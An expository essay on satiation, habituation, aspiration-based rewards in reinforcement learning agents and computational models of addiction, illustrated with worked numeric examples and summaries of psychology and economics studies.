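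This is hard to explain with a single drive for energy, since a person who has eaten enough should then refuse all food. Redden argues that satiation is largely not physiological. Liking for a food can fall within a couple of minutes, before digestion could have much effect, and people with amnesia satiate less because they don't remember having eaten. Even imagining eating a food can reduce the desire for it. Bodily need clearly matters too, as the thirsty animals showed, so the drive model probably describes one of several causes.

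Because satiation depends on variety and timing, people can control it to some extent. Redden suggests slowing satiation for activities they want to do more and speeding it up for ones they want to do less. For example, someone might vary their exercise but always buy the same flavour of crisps. People aren't very good at this by instinct. In one experiment, breaks made a massage more enjoyable for longer, but people asked beforehand chose no breaks.

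### Learning what an outcome is worth in a new state

If rewards change with need, no single set of learned values is right for both a hungry agent and a full one. In simulations by Uchida and colleagues, a Q-learner started with a nutrition level of 100, below the ideal of 200, and kept only one value estimate for eating and one for doing nothing. The estimate for eating soon became the higher of the two and stayed higher for some time after the level passed 200, so the agent kept eating until enough unpleasant meals had lowered it.

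Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by making the internal state part of the situation the agent learns about. But an agent that distinguishes ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst must then learn 100 estimates for every activity in every place. A planner that knows a meal restores 2 units can calculate the reward for any deficit, even one at which it has never eaten.

Rats don't seem to do this calculation when they work for food. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The thirsty rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

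Similarly, rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry did not immediately press less when full, and rats that learned while full did not immediately press more when hungry. Their pressing changed only after they had eaten the food in their new state. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine call this incentive learning. Researchers have found the same thing with warmth, sex and drug states.

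Animals may need some experience even to connect hunger with food. Burton and Balleine cite a study in which young rats deprived of food for the first time ate too little to make up for what they had missed, but ate more on later occasions. In another, rat pups did not look for food when hungry unless they had previously eaten while hungry.

The effect is specific to actions an animal performs for the sake of their outcome. A change in need directly affects habits and reactions to cues, such as approaching a light that has signalled food. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) models how need changes reactions to cues. As Keramati and Gutkin describe it, a cue's attraction is its learned value multiplied by a factor that depends on the animal's present state, so a cue worth 10 in the original state could immediately be worth 20 to a needier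 animal.

Satiation can make an animal stop eating without any learning, but the animal may keep working for food it no longer wants. The same need for incentive learning can also delay a helpful change. If people are like rats in this respect, someone who has only exercised when relaxed may not think of exercise as a remedy for stress until they have tried it while stressed.

### Choosing a snack for next week

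People also have trouble allowing for a change of state they know is coming. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack that the experimenters would bring a week later. The options were fruit (apples and bananas) or other snacks (chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts). Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The delivery was also due at one of these two times, and people knew which. When the experimenters returned, they let everyone choose again.

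| State when choosing in advance | State at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Chose an unhealthy snack at delivery (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The figures for delivery can be calculated from the numbers of people who changed their minds. People who expected to be hungry chose more unhealthy snacks in advance, so they did allow for their future hunger. But their present hunger also affected their choices, although it was irrelevant to what they would want in a week. Among people who would be full when the snack arrived, 44% of those who chose while hungry picked an unhealthy one, compared with 26% of those who chose while full.

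Read and van Leeuwen call this an "intrapersonal empathy gap" because it resembles the difficulty of imagining someone else's feelings. They used the time of day to vary hunger, so late-afternoon tiredness might explain part of the difference.

The larger shift came at delivery. Most people who had chosen fruit changed to an unhealthy snack, while hardly anyone changed the other way. Hunger cannot explain all of this, because even among people who were full on both occasions, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%.

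Read and van Leeuwen explain the change by assuming that people give extra weight to whatever they will get immediately. In their example, a healthy option gives 25 at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one gives 100 at both times. If a person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value, then when both options are available now, the healthy one is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 50 = 150. When both are a week away, everything counts at half, so the healthy one is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100. The person therefore plans to eat fruit a week ahead but takes the chocolate when the time comes.

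The advance choice still had some influence. People who chose while full ended up with slightly more fruit than people who chose while hungry, even when both groups were in the same state at delivery. Read and van Leeuwen noticed this only after seeing the results, but they suggest that planning to eat well is worthwhile even for people who are likely to give in. Choosing while full would have had a much larger effect if people had not been offered a second choice.

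## Habituation and rewards measured against expectation

Drive reduction can't explain habituation, which makes a daily treat less enjoyable even to a hungry agent. The simplest model of it subtracts a reference level from every reward. If x is the reward the agent gets and m is its reference level, the felt reward is x − m. After each step, the reference level moves part of the way towards what the agent has just received:

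m ← m + a(x − m),

where the adjustment rate a is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an activity always gives 10, the reference level starts at 0 and the adjustment rate is 0.5. The agent does the activity three times and then stops.

| Step | Reward | Reference level | Felt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 (stopped) | 0 | 8.75 | −8.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.38 | −4.38 |
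| 6 | 0 | 2.19 | −2.19 |

The three pleasures add up to 17.5. If the agent never goes back to the activity, the losses after stopping also add up to 17.5. The totals match because the reference level moves by a times the felt reward at every step, so the felt rewards always add up to the total change in the reference level divided by a. Cutting down slowly would spread the loss over more steps without making it smaller.

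### Giving up an old activity for a better one

Habituation makes a switch harder at first. If an agent is used to +5 from a daily treat, a first session of exercise with a reward of −1 feels like −1 − 5 = −6. The next two sessions feel like −3 and −1.5, because the agent also gets used to being tired. If the new activity is pleasant, its pleasure fades in the same way.

But none of this has to change what the agent chooses. At any moment the agent subtracts the same reference level from both activities, so the treat's immediate reward is still 6 above that of exercise. Looking ahead doesn't change the ranking either. An extra unit of reward today raises later reference levels, which reduces what the unit is worth to the agent over time from 1 to

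(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − a)),

or about 0.18 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Every reward shrinks by the same proportion, so an agent with no fixed end to its life ranks its plans exactly as it would without habituation.

The ranking can change if losses hurt more than equal gains please. Suppose the agent is used to 10 from an old activity, and a new one gives 4 the first time and 12 ever after. Without habituation, the agent loses 6 once and then gains 2 every time, and those gains are worth 18 at a discount factor of 0.9. With habituation, the later gains feel like 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which are worth only 8.2 but still outweigh the loss of 6. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) cites a gambling experiment from which Robb Rutledge and colleagues estimated that people weigh losses about 1.7 times as heavily as gains. At that weight, the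 initial loss counts as 10.2, so the agent stays with the worse activity. Without habituation it would still switch, because the later gains would be worth 18.

An activity keeps its appeal longer if its reward keeps rising. If the reward rises by 1 each time and the adjustment rate is 0.5, the reference level never catches up, and the felt reward settles at 2. A runner who keeps getting slightly faster may therefore go on enjoying the sport for longer than one who has stopped improving.

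### Why evolution might favour a moving reference level

Luis Rayo and Gary Becker argued in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) that an agent that cannot perceive small differences in reward might choose better if its reference level moves. In their model, pleasure has a minimum and a maximum, and the agent can't distinguish two options that give too similar amounts of pleasure. Suppose pleasure runs from 0 to 10 and the agent notices only differences of at least 1. If this scale has to cover every amount of food from 0 to 1,000 units, the agent will miss any difference smaller than 100. If today's options all lie between 480 and 520, stretching the scale over that range lets the agent notice a difference of 4. The best scale therefore depends on what the agent can currently expect.

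Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare this to choosing the right range on a voltmeter. In their model, an agent chooses between two options worth between 0 and 1 but perceives only which of several intervals each option falls in. If both fall in the same interval, it guesses and is wrong half the time. Mistakes are least likely when the boundaries are set so that an option is equally likely to fall in each interval. With N boundaries, the chance of a mistake is then 1/(2(N + 1)), or 5% with nine.

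Suppose all values are equally likely at first, so the nine boundaries are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If utility is the number of boundaries an option exceeds, the agent's average utility is 4.5. Then its options improve, and the probability that an option is worth less than x falls from x to x⁵. With the old boundaries, average utility rises to 7.8, but the agent now makes mistakes 13.7% of the time because most options fall in the top few intervals. The best boundaries now run from 0.63 to 0.98. Once the boundaries move there, mistakes return to 5% and average utility returns to 4.5, although the options are no worse than before the move.

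Robson and Robalino show that a simple rule can move the boundaries. Whenever an outcome lands in an interval, both ends move slightly inwards. In a simulation of the same change, average utility rose sharply and then returned to its original level.

In this argument, fading pleasure is a side effect of good judgement. Some evidence supports its premise that brains represent utility physically. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which the firing of two monkeys' dopamine neurons after unexpected juice matched the utilities that the experimenters had inferred from the monkeys' choices. The experiment doesn't show that anything like the boundary rule operates in the brain. Robson and Robalino are more tentative about whether the utility that drives choice is the same thing as pleasure.

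### Learning faster by expecting more

A moving reference level might help even an agent that perceives rewards exactly. In 2022, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave simulated Q-learners a reward with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ).

Here r is the reward from the task and Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took. The second part works much like the basic model because Q is learned from experience. The third part compares the reward with an aspiration level ρ, which the designer sets. Dubey and colleagues measured success by task reward and, like Singh and colleagues in their work on optimal rewards, searched for the weights that earned the most of it over a lifetime.

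The agents lived on a walled grid with one food square worth +1, some poison squares worth −1 and some squares that were hard to leave. In one version, an agent that found the food could stay there. In another, each meal sent it to a random square. Some versions also moved the food to a different corner every 1,250 steps or used a larger grid, where the food was about twice as far away.

| Environment and length of life | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
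|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food, 2,500 steps | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7 × 7, each meal moves the agent, 12,500 steps | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves, 5,000 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, each meal moves the agent, 12,500 steps | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing rewards with an aspiration level. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets a reward of −0.95 on an empty square, so it soon prefers squares it hasn't visited, which it still values at 0. An agent that gets only the task reward receives 0 on an empty square and wanders at random until it finds food. Measuring rewards against expectation alone barely helped when the food stayed in one place.

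Expectation was more useful when the food moved. Dubey and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent that gets only the task reward learns a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for staying at the food. The value is 5 for an agent that compares each reward with 0.95, and 1.04 for one that uses both expectation and comparison at full weight. If the food then disappears and the learning rate is 0.1, the first agent's estimate falls by only 0.1% on the next step, the second's by 2% and the third's by 19%.

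So habituation can help redirect an agent by keeping it from valuing an old activity so highly that it takes a long time to give that activity up. But this helps only once the activity has stopped giving rewards. A treat that still gives +5 every day never falls short of what the agent expects, however much it harms the agent's health.

### Are the faster learners unhappier?

Dubey and colleagues treat the reward f as the agent's momentary happiness. By this measure, agents that used only expectation got small boosts on their first few visits to the food, and then their happiness stayed about the same for the rest of their lives. The most successful agents were usually moderately unhappy. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but collected little food. For example, an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a reward of +0.1 on every empty square, so it has little reason to look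 for anything better.

This measure depends heavily on how one writes down the reward. In a task with no final state, subtracting 0.9 from every reward affects a Q-learner's choices in the same way as leaving the rewards alone and starting all of its estimates at 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. But the agent with the higher starting estimates would receive 0 on an empty square instead of −0.9. The Q-learning formula therefore implies that, for an agent that uses only comparison in such a task, comparison can be reduced to optimistic starting estimates, although Dubey and colleagues conclude from their own tests that it can't.

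For a similar reason, Daswani and Leike object to equating happiness with reward, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent's problem unchanged. They define happiness as surprise, the prediction error that a Q-learner uses to correct its estimates. By this definition the two agents are equally unhappy on their first empty square, where the comparing agent's surprise is −0.9 and the optimistic agent's is 0 + 0.99 × 90 − 90 = −0.9.

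Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero. A well-informed treat-eater gets 5 now and faces a later −8, discounted to −7.2, so its surprise is 5 − 7.2 − (−2.2) = 0. A well-informed exerciser's surprise is also 0, so happiness in this sense can't show which of them is living well, though it can show that an agent is still learning. In one of their examples, staying put always gives 0, while moving gives −1 once and then 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never moves and is never surprised. An optimistic one moves, is briefly unhappy, and is then happy until its estimates catch up.

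### When comparison does harm

An aspiration level that helps an agent find a reward can later make the agent avoid it. On the 13 × 13 grid, some agents that used only comparison visited the squares beside the food more often than the food itself. Dubey and colleagues found the reason in a simpler version, where every meal sent the agent back to its starting area. Rewards in that area had fallen below the agent's aspiration level so often that it valued the area very negatively, so it put off eating to avoid going back. It collected 132 units of food on average. Adding expectation raised this to 145, because when an agent expects a bad outcome from an empty square, finding nothing there is better than expected. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's lifetime also raised the average to 145.

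Comparing rewards with an aspiration level doesn't help when the options pay nearly the same. Dubey and colleagues gave agents 5,000 choices among ten options with random payoffs. In one test, the best option paid 1 on average and the others between 0.87 and 0.97. Agents earned a total of 4,792 without comparison and 4,786 with a fixed aspiration level, so comparison made them feel worse without earning them more. When the other options varied more widely, from −1 to 0.9, a fixed aspiration level raised the total from 4,384 to 4,649. But a standard method that favours options the agent has rarely tried reached 4,876 without aspirations.

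When the average payoffs kept drifting, a fixed aspiration level reduced the total from 32,220 to 30,880, while one that rose by 0.005 at every step increased it to 34,609. Starting from 1.5, the rising level would reach about 26.5 by the end of the agent's life. The agent's reward, measured against this level, kept falling even as its payoffs grew. The designer chose the rising schedule by trying many in advance, which a person setting their own aspirations cannot do.

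### Telling habituation from satiation

The two effects look alike while an activity continues, since both make the next portion less enjoyable. Manel Baucells and Rakesh Sarin combined them in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (2010). Let x be the amount consumed, m the reference level and s the satiation left over from earlier consumption. The utility of a step is

v(s + x − m) − v(s),

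where v is a function that flattens out as its input grows. The reference level moves towards x as before, and satiation becomes a fraction of s + x − m. A satiated agent starts further along the flat part of v, so another portion adds less. A habituated agent subtracts more from the portion before counting it.

Suppose v is the square root, with v(−z) = −√z for losses. The agent consumes 9 units three times, stops for three steps and starts again. Both the adjustment rate and the fraction of satiation that remains are 0.5.

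| Step | Amount | Utility with satiation only | Utility with habituation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.55 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.98 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1.40 |
| 7 | 9 | 2.17 | 2.83 |

The two effects differ during the break. A satiated agent doesn't mind the break and enjoys the activity more afterwards. A habituated agent also recovers its enjoyment, but it feels deprived in the meantime. When both effects are present, deprivation can push s below zero, and the agent then craves the activity.

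Researchers don't always separate habituation from satiation. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites several experiments as evidence of hedonic adaptation. In one, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between its tenth second and the end of its first minute. In another, people's enjoyment of a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. The sticker result is a better candidate for habituation. The song result looks more like satiation, because it happened within a minute and most people will enjoy the same song again another day.

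### Tastes that drift back to a baseline

Curmei and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that tastes themselves return to a fixed starting point. They simulate people whose tastes change in response to what a recommender system shows them. Under "mere exposure", people come to like what they see often, so each time they see an item, their taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it. In the paper's version of hedonic adaptation, their taste also moves a fixed fraction of the way back towards the starting point, whatever they have seen.

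With adaptation alone, every simulated person ended up at the baseline. When Curmei and colleagues combined it with mere exposure, the baseline pulled people's tastes in its direction without cancelling the effect of what they saw. For example, suppose someone's baseline taste for sport is −1 and a recommender shows them only sport, which is at +1. If exposure closes 10% of the gap each time and adaptation closes 1%, their taste settles where the two pulls balance:

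0.1 × (1 − π) = 0.01 × (π + 1), so π ≈ 0.82.

If the recommender then stops showing them sport, their taste moves halfway back to −1 in about 69 steps. In this model, learning can redirect a taste but has to continue for the change to last.

Curmei and colleagues also simulated tastes that strengthen after a pleasant surprise and weaken after a disappointment. The simulated tastes rose and fell, much like the purchases of Day's consumer. A person who kept seeing their favorite item expected more and more from it, until a slight disappointment started them growing bored with it. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for this pattern, and they say their models need to be tested on real data.

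A weakness of the model is that it assumes what people like returns to a baseline, when the evidence for such a return is about how happy they are. A person who has grown used to jazz may be no happier than before they discovered it and still prefer jazz to everything else.

### Agents that choose goals by expected surprise

If reaching a goal soon stops being rewarding, an agent could use that fact to decide what to pursue next. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that sets its own goals and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the one it has chosen. An agent that always chose the most valuable goal would keep picking the nearest one it could reach. Gershman's agent instead picks the goal with the highest expected surprise, which turns out to be

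U = V − V̂,

where V is what pursuing the goal is really worth and V̂ is the agent's current estimate.

Suppose goal A is worth 0.9 and the agent knows it, goal B is worth 0.6 but the agent estimates 0.2, and goal C is impossible, which the agent also knows. Expected surprise is 0 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the agent pursues B. As it learns how to reach B, its estimate rises to 0.6 and the expected surprise falls to 0, so it no longer prefers B. The agent therefore favours goals that are neither trivial nor impossible. Gershman also considers mixing the two standards, value and expected surprise, so that the agent still has preferences when nothing can surprise it. With equal weights, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.5 at first, but B drops to 0.3 once the agent has mastered it, so the agent switches to A.

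The agent would have to predict how wrong its own estimates are, which is difficult, and Gershman says the idea isn't yet a fully worked-out algorithm. He argues that the agent would at least find it hard to deceive itself. If it rated every state highly, it would also expect every state to be good, so it would have no surprise to pursue.

Expected surprise can also keep an agent from learning that something is bad for it. An agent whose estimate is too optimistic will tend to avoid finding out the truth, because the truth would be a negative surprise. Gershman cites a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tended to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. Similarly, someone who is too optimistic about the effects of their diet might put off a blood test that would have changed their mind.

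The proposal also does nothing to ensure that the chosen goals are good ones. Gershman's examples include a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs, and people with addictions who plan carefully to get drugs. An agent that tires of every goal it masters is unlikely to spend its life on one harmful activity, but it may move on to another harmful one.

### The hedonic treadmill in people

The idea that people return to a baseline level of happiness after good or bad events has been called the hedonic treadmill since a 1971 paper by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. Its best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, in which people rated their present happiness from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.00 among 22 lottery winners, 3.82 among 22 people who had not won, and 2.96 among 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners also took less pleasure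 in everyday events, as one would expect if their reference level had risen.

Curmei and colleagues summarise the study as finding that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness, but the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group. The result for the winners is also weak evidence of habituation, because Brickman and his colleagues interviewed people only once and so could not show that anyone's happiness had risen and then fallen. With 22 winners, they could also easily have missed a moderate lasting gain.

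A much larger study found such a gain. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less or nothing, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effect on their reported happiness was smaller. Money may therefore improve people's judgement of their lives for longer than it improves their mood.

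Daswani and Leike say that most studies of major life changes have found a return to baseline. Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon, in a 2006 paper that Daswani and Leike cite, are more critical of the theory than this suggests. They argue that people's baselines differ, that a baseline can change, and that some people adapt to an event while others don't. Lucas also found, in surveys that followed the same people for years, that those who became disabled had lasting falls in life satisfaction.

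Robson and Robalino discuss a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, in which students in Michigan predicted that people in Los Angeles would be more satisfied with their lives. Students in the two places were in fact about equally satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman think such predictions could lead someone to move by mistake. Robson and Larry Samuelson replied, using Rayo and Becker's model, that the prediction can lead to a good decision about moving even if the extra satisfaction later disappears. The 1998 study compares different people in two places, so it can't show how a person's satisfaction changes after a move.

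Over a few minutes, people's happiness seems to depend on their expectations. Rutledge and colleagues asked 18,420 people to choose between sure payments and gambles on their phones and to rate their happiness every two or three rounds. Recent surprises helped to predict the ratings. But when Daswani and Leike tested their own definition of happiness on the same data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, slightly below the 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward was close to zero, which made a reward nearly the same as a surprise.

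Ratings over longer periods also can't show whether people's feelings have adapted to a change or only their use of the scale has. Someone who rates their happiness 7 out of 10 both before a change and ten years after it may feel the same, or may feel better but expect more of a 7. If the Swedish winners' ratings are reliable, though, people's reference levels don't fully catch up with every improvement, and the basic model overstates how much of the benefit of a better life will fade.

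## When learning strengthens a harmful preference

Satiation and habituation make an activity less appealing as an agent repeats it. But some harmful activities become more appealing with repetition, or the agent keeps choosing them after learning what they lead to. Researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly to understand drug addiction. Long-run success here means health over many years for people, and the amount of food the animal gets in the animal experiments.

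### A surprise that learning can't cancel

Normal learning stops when the agent's estimates are correct, because nothing surprises it any more. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals this surprise in the brain. Dopamine cells fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward, and they stop responding to the reward once a cue reliably predicts it. But cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected the drug. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) worked out how this would affect a learner.

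In the notation of Q-learning, and leaving out an extra discount that Redish applies to delayed rewards, the surprise from taking a drug is

δ = max{r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) + D, D},

where D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine. The surprise can therefore never fall below D, however high the agent's estimate already is. Without this floor, the estimate would settle at D above its correct value, and the drug would only seem like a slightly larger reward.

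Suppose the treat affected dopamine in this way, with D equal to 1. As before, illness worth −8 comes one step later, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Pass | Ordinary treat | Treat that acts on dopamine | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 4.0 | 0.925 |
| 5 | −1.01 | 5.0 | 1.96 |
| 20 | −2.20 | 12.5 | 2.60 |

The agent still learns that illness follows the treat and how bad the illness is. But this knowledge no longer lowers its estimate for the treat, and the estimate rises by 0.5 every time.

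In Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025, so it came to dominate the agents' choices gradually. The agents still chose a different reward if it was large enough, but the more drug experience they had, the larger it had to be. Raising the cost reduced drug use less than it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish concluded that paying people to stay off drugs should work best early in an addiction. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the drug's value really grows without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated use. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved much as before.

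### Testing the model with rats

Experimenters can use an effect called blocking to test whether a drug always causes a positive surprise. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that is later switched on with the tone, because the tone already predicts the food and nothing surprises the rat. If the drug always causes a positive surprise, a rat that gets the drug instead of food should learn about the light as well.

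In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found blocking even when the outcome was a drug. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes this result and another that went against his model. In 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose causes a positive surprise, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction.

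Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) got more favourable results in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* when they looked at differences between rats. All of their rats showed blocking with food. Most also showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. Redish thinks his model may describe only the minority of animals, and of people, who lose control of their drug use. However, his original paper predicted no blocking with cocaine in general, and he narrowed the claim only after the early tests had failed. Nobody knows whether rats that will cross an electrified floor for cocaine show blocking, and testing them would be a good check on the narrower claim.

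Dezfouli and colleagues changed the model instead. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), long-term drug use raises the level a reward must exceed, much as the reference level rises in habituation. This version allows blocking with cocaine. It also explains why long-term users might become more impulsive about non-drug rewards.

It's also unclear whether addiction gives a drug a single, very high value across decisions. Redish describes experiments in which rats worked harder for cocaine than for saccharin, an artificial sweetener, when each reward took more lever presses than the last. But when the same rats could choose between a lever for each, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish proposes that different decision systems in the brain control the two tasks and value cocaine differently. In a later study, a minority of rats chose cocaine, and these were the rats that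 overvalued it in other tests.

### Learning too little from bad results

A drug could also distort learning by making losses count for less. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* fitted animals' choices with a learning model that had separate learning rates for wins and losses. Cocaine and amphetamine sharply lowered the learning rate for losses and left the rate for wins unchanged.

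Suppose an activity gives +10 or −10 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. If the learning rate is 0.5 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, the agent's estimate Q will vary around the level at which the two balance:

0.5 × (10 − Q) = 0.1 × (Q + 10), so Q ≈ 6.7.

More experience won't correct this estimate, even though the agent notices every loss. If the outcome were always the same, the agent would still learn the correct value, but more slowly when the outcome was worse than expected.

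An explanation of addiction based only on a drug's chemistry can't account for gambling, and *Disordered gambling* objects that Redish's 2004 model seems to imply that only drugs are addictive. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* offers a possible answer. It simulates an agent that uses a simplified description of its situation, suited to going straight for a reward. If the agent never revises this description, its estimates stay wrong and the reward keeps surprising it, with no drug involved.

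Redish and his colleagues proposed another explanation in 2007. In their simulations, a win raised the value the gambler assigned to the current situation, but a loss made the gambler conclude that the situation had been a different one. For example, someone who loses on a slot machine might decide that the machine is unlucky on Tuesdays. The high value learned from earlier wins then survives, no matter how much money the gambler loses.

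### Rational addiction

The drug users in these models make mistakes, but in 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that someone could become addicted without making any. In their theory of rational addiction, past use does harm and also makes present use more appealing, which economists call "habit formation". The user weighs both effects and chooses the plan with the highest total utility. Addiction develops when the growing appeal of the drug outweighs its bad consequences.

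Suppose a smoker's utility in a year is

(10 + 0.5L)c − c²/2 − 9L − pc,

where c is the number of cigarettes a day, L is last year's number and p is the price. Each of last year's daily cigarettes makes smoking more appealing this year but lowers utility by 9 through worse health. A person who has never smoked is planning for two years and has a discount factor of 0.8.

| Price this year | Price next year | Best number this year | Best number next year |
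|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A price rise announced for next year therefore reduces smoking now, because part of the appeal of smoking now is that it will make next year's cigarettes more enjoyable. A smoker who ignored the future would smoke 8 a day this year with or without the announcement. This response to future prices is the theory's best-known prediction, but finding it wouldn't prove that smokers have no self-control problem, since people who expect to give in to temptation can also plan ahead.

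Good evidence shows that incentives affect drug use. Holton and Berridge, in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, point out that most people with addictions recover by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Airline pilots and anaesthesiologists are remarkably good at stopping when they face frequent drug tests and would be dismissed for failing. Higher prices also reduce drug use, although Redish's 2004 model predicts that users will respond less to price as their experience grows.

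Holton and Berridge still don't think an ordinary choice model can explain the most distinctive features of addiction. In Becker and Murphy's model, a user may keep taking a drug to avoid withdrawal. People who have been through withdrawal should then be unlikely to start again, because they no longer have withdrawal to avoid and they know from experience how bad addiction is. Yet they are much more likely to take up the drug again than people who never used it are to start, and they often do so after seeing something they associate with it. Cocaine is also highly addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are fairly mild.

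A defender could reply that the effect of past use may outlast withdrawal. In the smoking example, L could fade over many years, so a former smoker would still find cigarettes unusually appealing. This would explain why relapse is common, but not why a familiar street corner or a packet on a table so often triggers it. It also doesn't fit people who relapse because they still want the drug without liking it. Holton and Berridge think neither beliefs nor other desires do much to weaken this wanting, though people can still resist it with effort.

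### Preferences that reverse as the choice approaches

Becker and Murphy assume a constant discount factor. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long argued that the way people actually discount the future explains much of addiction. Redish and colleagues listed many separate weaknesses in decision-making that could cause addiction. Ainslie replied in *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have their impact through the common currency* (2008) that all of them must work through discounted reward.

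A common formula for people's steeper discounting of the near future, called hyperbolic discounting, gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k is larger for less patient agents. It also fits other animals. Suppose k is 1, each step is a day, and the later payoffs from the treat and exercise come three days after the choice. Seen t days ahead, the treat is worth 5/(1 + t) − 8/(4 + t) and exercise is worth −1/(1 + t) + 4/(4 + t). Exercise has the higher value when

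12/(4 + t) > 6/(1 + t), which simplifies to t > 2.

| Days until the choice | Treat | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.12 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The agent plans to exercise but then eats the treat. It has learned nothing new in between, and its payoff estimates are correct throughout. An agent with a constant discount factor would rank the two options the same way every day, and would prefer exercise if the factor was above about 0.79.

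According to Redish, people with addictions discount the future especially steeply. Steep discounting could help cause addiction, but it could also result from drug use, as in the model by Dezfouli and colleagues. Some studies have found that imagining future events in detail makes people more patient and reduces their drug use. Redish says it is still unclear whether they use less because they become more patient.

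### Willpower as a matter of precedent

Ainslie thinks people can resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for later ones. Someone who sees today's treat as an exception loses little by eating it. If they think eating it today means eating one every day, they have to compare daily treats with daily exercise, and most of those days are far enough away for exercise to look better.

In the example, the agent values the treat more than exercise by 3 for today and by 0.6 for tomorrow. It values them equally for the day after tomorrow, and prefers exercise for every day after that. If the agent treats 15 daily choices as one, it prefers exercise by a total of 0.03. With a constant discount factor, grouping choices would make no difference, because the agent would prefer the same activity for every day.

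The agent has to believe that today's choice will affect later ones. Suppose it looks 60 days ahead. If resisting today guaranteed exercise instead of a treat on each of those days, the later gains would be worth about 9.75. The agent gives up 3 by resisting today, so resisting is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's chance of exercising on each later day by at least 31 percentage points.

Learning can make the problem worse. After several lapses, the agent may reasonably conclude that one good day is weak evidence that the next will be good, which gives it less reason to resist temptation. A person who protects a rule by inventing exceptions, such as birthdays, can also learn that another exception is always available. Because a single lapse can seem so damaging, people may also become rigid about rules that no longer help them.

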